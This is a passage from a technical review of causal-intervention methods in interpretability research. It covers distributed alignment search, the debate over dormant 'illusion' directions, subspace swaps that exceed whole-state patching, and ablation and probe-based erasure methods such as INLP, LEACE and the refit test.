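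It also suggests that such directions are common. Any MLP between a writer and a reader receives the feature from the residual stream, and its non-linearity tends to preserve the distinction, so some null-space direction will track it. The compressing matrix can produce any vector in the residual stream, so some other direction can imitate the writer's signal, and DAS only needs to combine these two directions.

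For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, a larger model, and 40 pairs of facts from eight relations. For each pair, they trained a direction to change the model's answer, for example to make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Swapping activations along these directions often changed the answer. The effect again disappeared when they removed the null-space part, and swapping the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

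Makelov and colleagues connect this with ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to an MLP's weights. ROME works even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored, which had puzzled researchers. In layers 20 to 35, they closely approximated ROME's edits with interventions on single directions. When they removed the null-space part of these directions, the probability of the new answer rose by less than a thousandth of the maximum possible increase. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, so its success is poor evidence about where the model stores the fact.

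### What a better-supported direction looks like

The residual direction in the table is the paper's success case. Swapping it also has a larger effect than swapping the whole state, so a larger effect alone doesn't prove an illusion. Makelov and colleagues trust this direction because other evidence agrees with the swap. They separately calculated which direction most strongly shifts the three reading heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, where 1 would mean identical directions and random ones typically give about 0.03. The DAS direction had 91% of its length in the subspace that these heads can read, compared with about half for a random direction. When the team measured what each component adds along the DAS direction, only the four writing heads added different amounts for the two kinds of sentence.

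Intervening on the residual stream at the last token also helps, because everything earlier layers have computed at that token has to pass through it, whereas the feature can bypass an MLP. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running DAS at such bottlenecks. They also ask researchers to check more than the final answer by splitting the direction into connected and disconnected parts, comparing how much each part varies in ordinary runs, swapping the whole component, and finding out what writes to the direction and what reads from it.

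### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, accept that the phenomenon occurs and expect it to be common, but they object to calling it an "illusion". They think these directions show how networks distribute information.

Their technical objection is to the test. They define an illusion as a large gap between the effect of swapping a direction and the effect of swapping only its part outside the null space, and they apply this definition to the network with the activation (x, 0, x). The third entry there is the direction (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees is faithful. Since the output weights are (0, 2, 1), this direction splits into a part that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). With x = 1 and x′ = 5, swapping the third entry gives 5. Swapping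 with (0, 0.4, 0.2) gives only 1.8, which is 20% of the intended change, so the faithful direction counts as an illusion under their definition.

The 20% depends on using the shortened vector without rescaling it, which shrinks the effect once when measuring the difference and again when adding it. Makelov and colleagues describe swapping the component along the line that the vector spans, which requires a vector of length one. That vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and swapping along it changes the output by (4/√5) × √5 = 4, the full amount, so the faithful direction passes. The supposedly illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because its connected part lies on the same line. A network with a single linear output has only one such line, so this example can't show whether the test works in larger networks.

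Wu and colleagues make a more general argument. The inputs to a network produce only some of the mathematically possible activations, and nothing makes the variation among these activations perpendicular to the null space of the next matrix. A good representation will therefore usually have a null-space part, so finding one is no reason to reject a direction. This seems right, and it means that the evidence in GPT-2 has to come from how much of the effect disappears when the experimenter removes that part. Removing it eliminated most of the effect for the MLP direction and about a tenth for the residual direction.

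They also question whether the pathway is really dormant. Rotate the first two entries of (x, 0, x) by 45°, and the network's output becomes the sum

x − x + x.

The first term comes from the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the second from the direction perpendicular to it in the same plane, and the third from the original third entry. In this description, the network copies its input by two routes, and a third contribution cancels one of them. Swapping the first term gives x′ − x + x = x′. The algebra is the same in both descriptions, and the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one set of axes.

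Their remaining objections are to the experiments. To them, a direction that changes 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right looks like a failure to find anything. In other work they had seen interchange intervention accuracies of around 85%. They add that a large percentage reduction in log odds can be trivial. For example, a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the wrong name taking the remaining probability, halves the log odds without affecting behaviour.

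That example is far from the actual case. GPT-2's average log odds were about 3.5, or 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and reducing the log odds by 46.7% lowers the odds to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that a shift of this size from one component is substantial, because several components normally contribute to the answer and three such shifts would reverse it. Both descriptions are accurate, and a paper that reports both measures lets readers judge the result.

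The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so a direction that works for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum might not work for any other facts. Wu and colleagues also point out that the matching algorithm is a dummy one, "return the source's answer", which would fit any model that gives answers. The name task avoids both problems because its test sentences were new and the intended answer differed from the source's.

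Wu and colleagues also object to the plots of how activations vary along the two parts, because a direction can correlate with a concept without affecting behaviour. This objection is weaker against the table, which reports interventions.

When they ran the name task themselves, they got nearly the same numbers, with 70% interchange intervention accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP activation. The output of layer 8's attention heads reached 48%. No single head scored above 0%, and the two most important heads together scored less than 20%, so information about the repeated name's position seems to be spread over many heads.

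### What remains in dispute

The two teams agree on most of the facts. Both find that the MLP contributes little to the task and that the residual direction is a good one. The teams also overlap, since Geiger is an author of the ICLR 2024 version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

They differ on whether a direction in the MLP can be a wrong explanation when swapping it has a real effect. Calling it wrong requires knowing what the right explanation would be, which Makelov and colleagues admit is hard to define. They concede that their small network contains cancelling routes if one rotates its axes. But they argue that the corresponding rotation in a transformer would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, and that components such as heads and MLPs do different enough jobs to be worth keeping separate. They also find it implausible that every MLP between a component that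 writes to the residual stream and one that reads from it contains two strong signals that cancel almost exactly. These are arguments from plausibility, though the experiment with random weights gives them considerable support.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* frames the question without relying on a theory of the right explanation. A dormant direction, by definition, doesn't vary across ordinary inputs, so moving the activation along it produces a state the network does not normally reach. One can check directly whether an intervention produces such a state.

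A positive result isn't conclusive, however, because such states are common. Suppose the activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from a point at (r, 0) and the second from a point at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The paper also found unusual activations in real models after three popular kinds of intervention, including Boundless DAS. It calls such a departure harmless if later computation ignores it and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, and stresses that the classification depends on the claim being tested.

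The hidden pathway doesn't affect an existence claim, but it invalidates the claim that the MLP normally passes the position of the repeated name to later layers. To make the second claim, a researcher should show that most of the effect remains without the disconnected part, and that activations along the direction already differ in ordinary runs.

### Maps more flexible than a subspace

Both teams swap linear subspaces. An experimenter could instead transform the activation with a non-linear invertible function, swap some coordinates of the result, and transform back. Researchers call the invertible function, linear or not, an *alignment map*. In DAS it is a rotation, which is linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter and colleagues, proves that if the map can be any invertible function, then for any network and any algorithm for the same task, there is a map that matches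 the two perfectly.

The theorem has five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are; no two inputs may share an activation at any layer; some activation at each layer must lead to each possible output; the algorithm's steps must fit into the order of the network's layers; and the network must solve the task. The proof relies heavily on the second assumption. If every input has its own activation, the activation identifies the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can act as a lookup table. It can assign to each activation the values the algorithm would compute for that input, and turn each swapped combination into an activation that leads to the required answer.

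The paper's experiments suggest that computers can learn such maps in practice. On the equality task that Geiger and colleagues used, the most complex maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy in a network with random weights. On the name task, they reached 100% in randomly initialised language models. But when the training and test sentences used different names, test accuracy was low. The maps apparently depended on the particular names used in training.

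The theorem does not cover linear maps, which have far less freedom than non-linear ones. On the equality task, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, while non-linear maps did almost perfectly at all of them. On the name task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. A high score for a linear subspace is still informative, because it could easily have been low.

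This evidence is not conclusive, because linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps on this evidence but say they cannot justify the preference formally. A low score for a linear map is also ambiguous, since the network might store the variable in a non-linear form.

The theorem is a problem for people who infer from high interchange intervention accuracy that the network implements their algorithm. They need to report how flexible their map was and test it on inputs unlike those they trained it on. The theorem doesn't undermine an existence claim about a linear subspace, because that claim rests on comparing measured effects and doesn't involve an algorithm.

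## Learned subspaces with larger effects than the whole state

Patching a learned part of an activation often changes the output more than patching the whole activation does. The trained residual direction in GPT-2 was one example. In the published scores from *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of grammatical tasks, directions from distributed alignment search (DAS) typically have two to three times the effect of whole-state patching.

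When a learned subspace has a larger effect than the whole state, the larger effect isn't stronger evidence that the subspace carries the variable, because part of the state can't carry the variable better than the whole state does. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that the extra effect comes mostly from the objective used to train the direction.

### How a part can exceed the whole

With Δ for the difference between the two activations and w for the gradient of the outcome, as before, swapping along a direction d of length one has the first-order effect

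(w · d)(d · Δ).

Now choose perpendicular directions d₁, d₂ and so on until they span the activation space. The parts of Δ along these directions add up to Δ, so

(w · d₁)(d₁ · Δ) + (w · d₂)(d₂ · Δ) + … = w · Δ,

which is the effect of whole-state patching. The same sum works for perpendicular subspaces of any rank and for averages over many pairs. A part therefore exceeds the whole exactly when the remaining parts have a negative total effect.

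In the earlier example, with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), swapping along the line through Δ or the line through w has the same effect as swapping the whole state, which is 1. Swapping along the line halfway between them, with direction (0.924, 0.383), adds 0.924 × (0.924, 0.383) = (0.854, 0.354), which has an effect of about 1.21. Swapping along the perpendicular line adds the rest of Δ, (0.146, −0.354), which has an effect of about −0.21.

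Patching along the halfway line has an extra effect of 0.21 because it changes the second entry, which is the same in both inputs. Whole-state patching also includes the opposite movement, so that entry stays the same. The halfway line has the largest effect of any line, but it doesn't isolate the variable better than the line through Δ, which contains everything that differs between the inputs.

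The size of the possible excess depends on the angle θ between w and Δ. Let |w| and |Δ| be their lengths, and let d lie between them at an angle φ from Δ. The effect of swapping along d is

|w||Δ| cos φ cos(θ − φ) = ½|w||Δ| (cos θ + cos(2φ − θ)).

The last cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when φ = θ/2, so the best direction is always halfway between the two. (Tilting d out of their plane only wastes some of its length.) The whole state's effect is |w||Δ| cos θ, and dividing the largest effect by it gives

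(1 + cos θ) / (2 cos θ).

| Angle between w and Δ | Largest single-direction effect, relative to the whole state |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1.0 |
| 45° | 1.2 |
| 60° | 1.5 |
| 80° | 3.4 |
| 89° | 29.1 |

At 90° the whole state has no effect, but the halfway direction still has an effect of ½|w||Δ|. Makelov and colleagues described this case of two inert parts.

The formula also holds for the average effect over many pairs if they all share one gradient direction, with Δ replaced by the average change, weighted by the size of each gradient. If the gradient directions differ, even the best single line can have a smaller average effect than the whole state. Suppose w and Δ are both (1, 0) for one pair and both (0, 1) for another. Whole-state patching has an effect of 1 on each pair, but every line averages only ½, because turning the line to increase its effect on one pair reduces its effect on the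 other by the same amount. Tanyel and Ayvaz found such a shortfall in the task of choosing between two names. When the sentences used twenty different names, no single direction they found matched the effect of the whole state in any model, although 16-dimensional DAS subspaces exceeded it.

### What the objective rewards

The network and the inputs determine the range of effects a direction can have, and the training objective determines where in that range the trained direction's effect falls. Tanyel and Ayvaz sort objectives by what each one requires of the effect.

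An *effect-seeking* objective keeps rewarding larger effects. The usual DAS loss, the cross-entropy −log p, does this until p, the probability of the target output after the swap, is close to 1. Suppose a model gives "bark" a probability of 0.6 on the source sentence. A swap that reproduces this probability has a loss of 0.51, while a swap that raises it to 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Training therefore favours the second swap, even though the model is less confident than that on the source sentence itself.

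A *target-aimed* objective is lowest when the swap has a chosen effect. An example is the squared error (e − T)², where e is the effect of the swap and T is the *total effect*, the change in log odds when the experimenter replaces the whole input. This error penalizes overshooting T as much as falling short by the same amount. Bao and colleagues' CDAS, a variant of DAS, similarly trains the swap to reproduce the source run's probabilities for all possible next tokens.

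A *representation-only* objective selects a subspace without using the effect of the swap. Linear probes and differences between class averages are examples. If every pair changes the activation along the same line, the difference between class averages lies on that line. Swapping along it is then the same as whole-state patching, so it can't have a larger effect.

### Changing only the objective

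Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this at the *readout*, the residual stream after the last layer at the last token. Everything that affects the next token passes through this state, so patching the whole state there has exactly the total effect T. They used fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and 90 tasks on grammar, sentiment, facts and names, which gave 1,168 usable combinations of model and task. For each combination, they trained single directions with different objectives from the same random starting points.

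With cross-entropy, the effect was significantly above T in 1,103 of the 1,168 combinations, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T. With squared error, the effect differed from T by a median of 3.0%, and with CDAS the median effects were between 0.91 and 1.06 times T. The model, inputs and starting directions were the same, so the difference must come from the objective.

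For the median angle of 79.7° mentioned earlier, the angle formula gives a maximum effect of about 3.3 times T. On tasks with two possible answers, applying the formula to angles measured on the training pairs predicted the largest effect of a single direction on the test pairs with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. These figures exclude Gemma-2, which compresses its final scores.

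The explanation also fits the 28 exceptions, the combinations in which some direction had an effect significantly above T but the cross-entropy direction did not. In all but one, the swap was supposed to replace "ever" with another word. The models typically gave "ever" a probability of only 0.003 to 0.006 before the swap, so lowering it further would raise the log odds a lot but barely reduce the cross-entropy.

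Cross-entropy DAS still exceeded T when the test prompts were about different facts from the training prompts, in 223 of the 224 combinations where some direction could exceed it. Held-out tests detect a direction that relies on chance features of the training pairs, but an overshoot shared by all pairs also appears on new ones. The excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different grammatical construction, mainly because no direction exceeded T on those sentences any more.

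### Effects where whole-state patching has none

Inside the network, one token position at one layer usually carries only part of the information, so researchers have to measure the whole-state effect at each site. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it across 78 tasks in six small models. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the input could reach. The median excess at those sites was 0.14 T.

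Swapping a single learned direction can have a much larger effect than swapping the whole state. In a movie review containing "I cherished it", swapping the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer by 0.09 T, but swapping a single DAS direction there moved it by 0.86 T.

Most of this difference came from attention. An attention head calculates a score for each earlier position and converts the scores into weights, which determine how much information it takes from each position. A swap can therefore change what a position passes on, how much attention it receives, or both. The geometry is the same as before, with the gradient of the attention score in place of w, so swapping along one direction can raise the score even when swapping the whole state leaves it unchanged. When the experimenters froze all later attention weights at their values from the run without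 a swap, the DAS effect at "cherished" fell from 0.86 T to 0.09 T. Over all sites, freezing the weights removed 58% of the total excess but only 10% of the total whole-state effect.

At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz call these sites *off-route*. Most of the DAS effects there were small, with a median of 0.04 T and nine in ten below 0.43 T. They resemble the effects of the hidden pathways from the previous section.

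The choice of target matters more inside the network than at the readout. A squared-error loss with target T still produced a median excess of 0.09 T, because T is too high a target for a site that carries only part of the effect. When the target was instead each site's own whole-state effect, the result was close to that effect, though this is a little circular because the direction was trained to match it.

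Comparing untrained directions gives more convincing evidence. Excluding the name tasks, swapping along the difference between class averages produced 0.88 times the total effect of swapping the whole state, and swapping along the average gradient produced 0.93 times. The direction halfway between these two produced 2.11 times the whole-state effect, though it wasn't trained on the output of a swap. The excess therefore depends on which direction the experimenter swaps, and training for a large effect selects directions like this one.

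In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in models. They added units to a later MLP that activate only beyond the range of values seen on any benchmark prompt, so the units didn't change the models' answers on those prompts. Switching the units off showed which swaps depended on them. In the three of their four designs where individual neurons behaved unusually, 81% to 100% of the answers that DAS successfully changed on a task with "he" and "she" depended mainly on the planted units.

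In GPT-2, they also added a penalty for unusual activity in later layers to the objective. The share of successes that relied mainly on planted units fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

In models without planted units, however, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful swaps with standard methods depended heavily on later neurons being outside their usual ranges. They tested this by clamping those neurons back into range and measuring how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. This test overlaps very little with the one that identified the 4,300 off-route sites, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The clamping test covers only MLP neurons at the last position, while most of the total off-route effect runs through attention. It also considers only swaps that change the answer, and an effect of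 0.04 T rarely changes it. And when the planted units kept every neuron within its usual range and only the combination was unusual, it detected at most 2.6% of the cases.

### The CausalGym ranking

CausalGym compares seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks. Each method's score is the largest change in log odds across parts of the sentence in each layer, averaged over layers. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS scored 9.95, a linear probe 3.42, the difference between class averages 2.91 and a random direction 0.01.

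Arora and colleagues were already cautious about this lead. They repeated the tasks with arbitrary answers, such as "dog" in place of "he" and "give" in place of "she", and subtracted the resulting score from the original one. After the subtraction, DAS scored 2.48 and the probe 3.79. Arora and colleagues suggested that much of DAS's advantage came from its access to the model's outputs during training.

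Tanyel and Ayvaz divided each published score by the score for whole-state patching, because subtracting a control score corrects for a whole task but doesn't measure how large an effect the network itself produces at a particular site. DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 112 of 1,740.

They also found a mistake in the released code that swapped the token positions of the base and the source, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. They corrected it and reran those tasks on the five Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. The score for the difference between class averages rose from 58–78% to 96–98% of the whole-state score, so the mistake largely explains this method's low published scores on these tasks. Retrained DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-state patching.

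DAS's lead came from having a larger effect than whole-state patching at the same sites, not from finding better places to intervene. Researchers rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models and measured whole-state patching at the sites where DAS did best. Whole-state patching had about the same effect there as at its own best sites.

Whole-state patching gave more support to the benchmark's conclusions about where information travels. In sentences like "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "No" makes "any" an acceptable continuation. Arora and colleagues concluded that Pythia-1B moves this information from "No" to "that", then to "has" and finally to the main verb. Whole-state patching shows the same path. But the DAS map also shows effects of 1.1 to 1.4 T at the first word from layer 6 onwards, where whole-state patching has an effect of at most 0.06 T. Someone with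 only the DAS map could wrongly conclude that the network still relies on the first word in those layers.

Some published effects that exceed the whole state's may be noise. Tigges and colleagues reported a score of 109.8% for a sentiment direction at a site where patching the whole state scores exactly 100%. A rerun with their code gave 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, which includes 100%.

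### Checking a learned effect in three steps

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose the following check for any learned direction or subspace:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with an uncertainty interval. Inside the network, try the site alone, and also measure how much it adds when you swap one other part of the sentence in the same layer. Use whichever effect is largest on the training pairs. At the readout, the whole-state effect is simply T.
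2. Divide the learned effect by the whole-state effect. If the interval for this ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as extra evidence about the site.
3. If the learned effect is significantly above zero but the whole-state effect isn't, don't use the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site. If the difference between them is also significant, report the site as off-route.

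In every case, it is worth repeating the learned swap with attention frozen to see how the effect reaches the output. For each test pair, the check takes at most five runs with a swap and needs no gradients.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects as multiples of T. The last row comes from a different sentence, "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very".

| Site | DAS effect | Whole-state effect | Ratio | DAS effect with attention frozen |
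|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | – | 0.006 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 0.43 |

The ratio of 0.62 in the first row is not evidence against the direction, because the reference can include an effect that the word has only in combination with another word. The last row shows a large off-route effect that mostly remains when attention is frozen, so freezing attention can't replace the comparison with the whole state.

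An existence claim still holds when the ratio is above 1, because the swap does change the output, usually by far more than a random swap does. But the size of the effect doesn't show that the network relies on the subspace to that extent, or that one method has found the variable more precisely than another. The ratio also doesn't identify a mechanism. The well-supported residual direction in GPT-2 has a larger effect than the whole state, while the disputed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

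### When the whole state is a poor reference

The check compares measured effects, so it doesn't depend on the first-order theory, which is much less reliable away from the readout. Inside the network, DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention, and ranking the sites by predicted excess only partly matched ranking them by actual excess (mean rank correlation 0.62). At the readout of Gemma-2, some direction exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 of 71 tasks, but in none when the experimenters removed the function that compresses the model's final scores.

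Patching the whole state at a site that covers only part of a layer mixes states from two sentences. In Pythia-410M, swapping the states at a review's adjective and verb moved the answer by about 120% of T in two layers, even though this swap involves no training. T is therefore not an upper limit on the effect at such a site.

The whole-state effect can also be too small. For example, a model might call a review negative only if three particular words are all negative. If all three are positive, swapping one or two of them doesn't change the output, although the model uses all three. The check changes at most one other part of the sentence, so it would find no whole-state effect at any of these words. A result of zero means that this test doesn't support the learned effect, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the site.

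The hardest case is when something else in the state partly cancels a real contribution. Suppose the source differs from the base in two properties, and one raises the log odds by 3 while the other lowers them by 2. Patching the whole state then raises the log odds by 1. Patching only a direction that perfectly isolates the first property raises them by 3, and anyone using the check would wrongly attribute 2 of that to the objective.

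Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this explanation on CausalGym's number-agreement tasks, where the paired sentences differ in both noun and number ("senators" and "minister"). They built new pairs that differ only in number. The models' median DAS effects ranged from 1.20 to 2.14 times T on the new pairs, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs, and changing only the noun had no effect on average. Cancellation by the noun therefore doesn't explain the excess. As they point out, the new pairs still don't separate number from other features of the plural form.

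For off-route sites, they argue that the output receives only the net effect, which is almost zero. This seems right about the site, but it doesn't show what the subspace does. In the earlier example, two entries both record brightness and have opposite weights, so their net effect is also zero, yet each entry contributes in every ordinary run. To test a claim about one of several contributions, researchers need pairs that change only that contribution. Whole-state patching on those pairs is then a fair reference. If the network always changes the contributions together, no such pairs exist.

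Whole-state patching is also the wrong reference when the intended answer differs from the source run's answer. RAVEL, a benchmark about facts, includes pairs where a swap should change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, and leave the others unchanged. Whole-state patching replaces all of them, so it can't pass this test. The task with Mary and John has the same problem at the readout. Copying the whole state from the "John and Mary" run gives "Mary", but swapping only the position of the repeated name should give "John". For claims like these, researchers should compare the result with the intended change instead.

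## Deleting a subspace

A swap shows that part of an activation can push the output towards another input's answer, but not whether the network can do its task without that part. To test this, researchers delete the part and measure how much accuracy falls. If it falls more than it does after a comparable deletion elsewhere, the network needs something in that subspace, at that site and on those inputs.

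Deletions are easier to run than swaps because they don't need pairs of inputs, but their results are harder to interpret. A swap should produce a specific new answer, such as "bark" instead of "barks", which random damage seldom does. A deletion is expected only to make performance worse, and almost any large edit does that. If performance stays the same after a deletion, the information may have reached the output by another route.

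### What replaces the deleted part

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a component's output into its average over many inputs and the variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. *Resample ablation* replaces the output with its value on a randomly chosen input. This is an interchange intervention with a random source, except that the researcher measures lost performance rather than a predicted change in the answer.

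The choice of replacement value matters most when the coordinate's average is far from zero. In the invented example from the first section, the coordinate along q₁ was 5 for "the dog" and 10 for "the dogs", with a cut-off of 7.5. Suppose that every singular subject gives 5, every plural subject gives 10, and the model uses the same cut-off. Zero ablation sets the coordinate to 0, which is further into the singular range than any real singular sentence, so the model always chooses "barks". A test set with only singular subjects would show no damage. Mean ablation sets the coordinate to 7.5, which favours neither answer but never occurs in a real sentence. Resampling gives 5 or 10, both ordinary values, but half the time the new value is the same as the old one.

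*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) shows when this matters. It deleted small sets of neurons by both methods and correlated the resulting drops in performance. The correlation was at least 0.988 in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are close to zero, but only 0.54 in GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero.

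### Deleting until a probe finds nothing

Researchers often use a probe to choose what to delete. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced *amnesic probing*, which removes a property such as part of speech from a language model's activations and tests whether the model gets worse at predicting words. They removed the property with *iterative null-space projection* (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues had developed a year earlier to remove bias from representations. It works as follows:

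1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the probe's directions out of the activations, so that this probe has nothing left to read.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance.

Let Rᵢ be the projection onto the directions of probe i. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) writes the final activation as

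(I − (R₀ + R₁ + … + Rₙ))h.

The projections can be added together when each probe's directions are perpendicular to those of the earlier probes. The researcher then deletes all the probes' directions while the model runs.

INLP can delete far more than the property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared it on BERT with two methods that delete fewer directions. *Mean projection* takes the difference between each class's average activation and the average of the other classes, and deletes these directions in one step. *LEACE*, by Belrose and colleagues, deletes the same number of directions and provably removes all linear information about the property. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly.

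| Deleted property | Method | Directions | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role (41 classes) | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Syntactic role | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Syntactic role | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Part of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
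| Part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

The fall to 8.7% is weak evidence that BERT needs syntactic roles, because random deletion did even more damage. The standard version of BERT has 768 dimensions, so deleting 779 directions probably leaves almost nothing of the activation. (In the original 2021 experiment, random deletion did slightly less damage than INLP, leaving 12.3% accuracy where INLP left 7.1%.) The smaller effects of mean projection and LEACE are much better evidence, because the random controls did almost no harm.

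### The refit test

A common shortcut is to run the loop only once, deleting the direction of a single probe. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows why this doesn't test whether a network needs a variable. Suppose the network stores a variable y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y perfectly from the second copy. If the rest of the network reads y from the second copy, accuracy stays the same, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need y. If it reads y from the first copy instead, accuracy collapses even though y is still in the activation.

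The *refit test* detects this problem by training a new probe on the activations after the deletion. If the new probe does as well as the old one, the deletion hasn't removed the variable, regardless of how it affected the network's accuracy.

The number of deletions needed depends on how the researcher chooses the directions. In this example, the difference between the class averages lies along (1, 1), so mean projection would remove both copies at once. A probe can use any direction that separates the classes, and there may be many.

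Jiang trained five kinds of small network, each with four layers and 128 dimensions: a transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2 (newer designs that update a running state as they read), and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. The networks had to give an answer after every token in three tasks. In Parity, the answer is whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In S₃, it is the order of three objects after a series of rearrangements, with six possibilities. In Dyck, it is the current nesting depth of a string of brackets, from 0 to 10.

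After Jiang deleted one direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. According to the main text, the same deletion reduced the networks' own accuracy on Parity and S₃ by 0 to 4.9%, which would normally suggest that they hardly used the variable. However, an appendix gives reductions of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer on Parity, so the low figures may depend on the set-up. On Dyck, the transformer lost nearly a third of its accuracy, although a new probe still read the depth perfectly.

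Jiang then ran the full loop, with a limit of 100 directions. The table shows some of the results, averaged over four training runs. A drop of 1 means the network did no better than chance, and a drop of 0 means it lost no performance.

| Task and network | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Drop | Drop with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
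| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| S₃, transformer | 96 | 0.19 (0.17) | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Dyck, transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |

In nine of the ten combinations of task and network for Parity and S₃, deleting the subspace caused a drop between 0.78 and 0.98, while deleting random subspaces of the same size caused drops of at most 0.04. Deleting only one direction would have led to the opposite conclusion.

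These results are better evidence about the method than about the networks. Jiang trained the networks to output the same variable that the probes read, so we would expect them to need it. The erasure was also incomplete in most cases, and only three of the fifteen combinations reached chance in every run before the limit. For LSTM on Parity, a new probe was still right 86% of the time, although the network had lost nearly all its accuracy. Under the refit test, this shows that the network depends on the deleted directions, but not that it fails because parity is missing.

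One run of Mamba on Parity had the opposite result. The loop finished after removing 23 directions and a new probe scored 0.514, but the network still solved the task as well as before. The deletion was at the last of the four layers, so no later layer could have recomputed parity from the input, and the information must have survived in a form that the linear probe missed. Jiang acknowledges that the loop removes only what linear probes can read and that the variable may survive in a non-linear form. A probe at chance is therefore good evidence of erasure but doesn't prove it.

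### When the control is destructive too

On Dyck, the loop deleted 100 of the 128 dimensions, but deleting 100 random ones also removed 59% of the transformer's above-chance accuracy. This makes it hard to show that the chosen directions matter more than random ones, so Jiang also compared the networks after 32 deletions. The transformer's drop was 0.83 for the chosen directions and 0.04 for random ones. The LSTM's drops were 0.57 and 0.28, which is weaker evidence.

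The same thing happened in larger, pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on these tasks. In Pythia-160M, deleting 256 of the 768 dimensions caused a drop of 0.92 on Dyck, compared with 0.42 for 256 random dimensions. On Parity, where the loop deleted 140 directions on average, the drops were 0.71 and 0.02. Wider models also seem to store the variable more redundantly, since only 4 of 16 runs at this scale reached chance before the loop hit its limit of 256 directions.

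Deleting 100 random dimensions out of 128 does not lower accuracy on Parity, even though, by the k/d formula, it removes on average 78% of the difference between the activations for "odd" and "even". The remaining 22% still points the right way, which can be enough to choose between two answers. The eleven depths in Dyck are presumably harder to tell apart when the differences between them shrink this much. Measuring log odds would reveal some of the damage that does not show up in accuracy.

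Researchers can avoid choosing a convenient number of deletions by plotting the drop against the number of directions deleted, for both the chosen subspace and the control. They can also use LEACE or mean projection, which delete only one direction for a variable with two values. Jiang tested only INLP, so it is unclear how these networks would respond to either method. Such a small deletion may leave non-linear information that later layers can use, so finding no damage would be less conclusive.

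### Which controls to match

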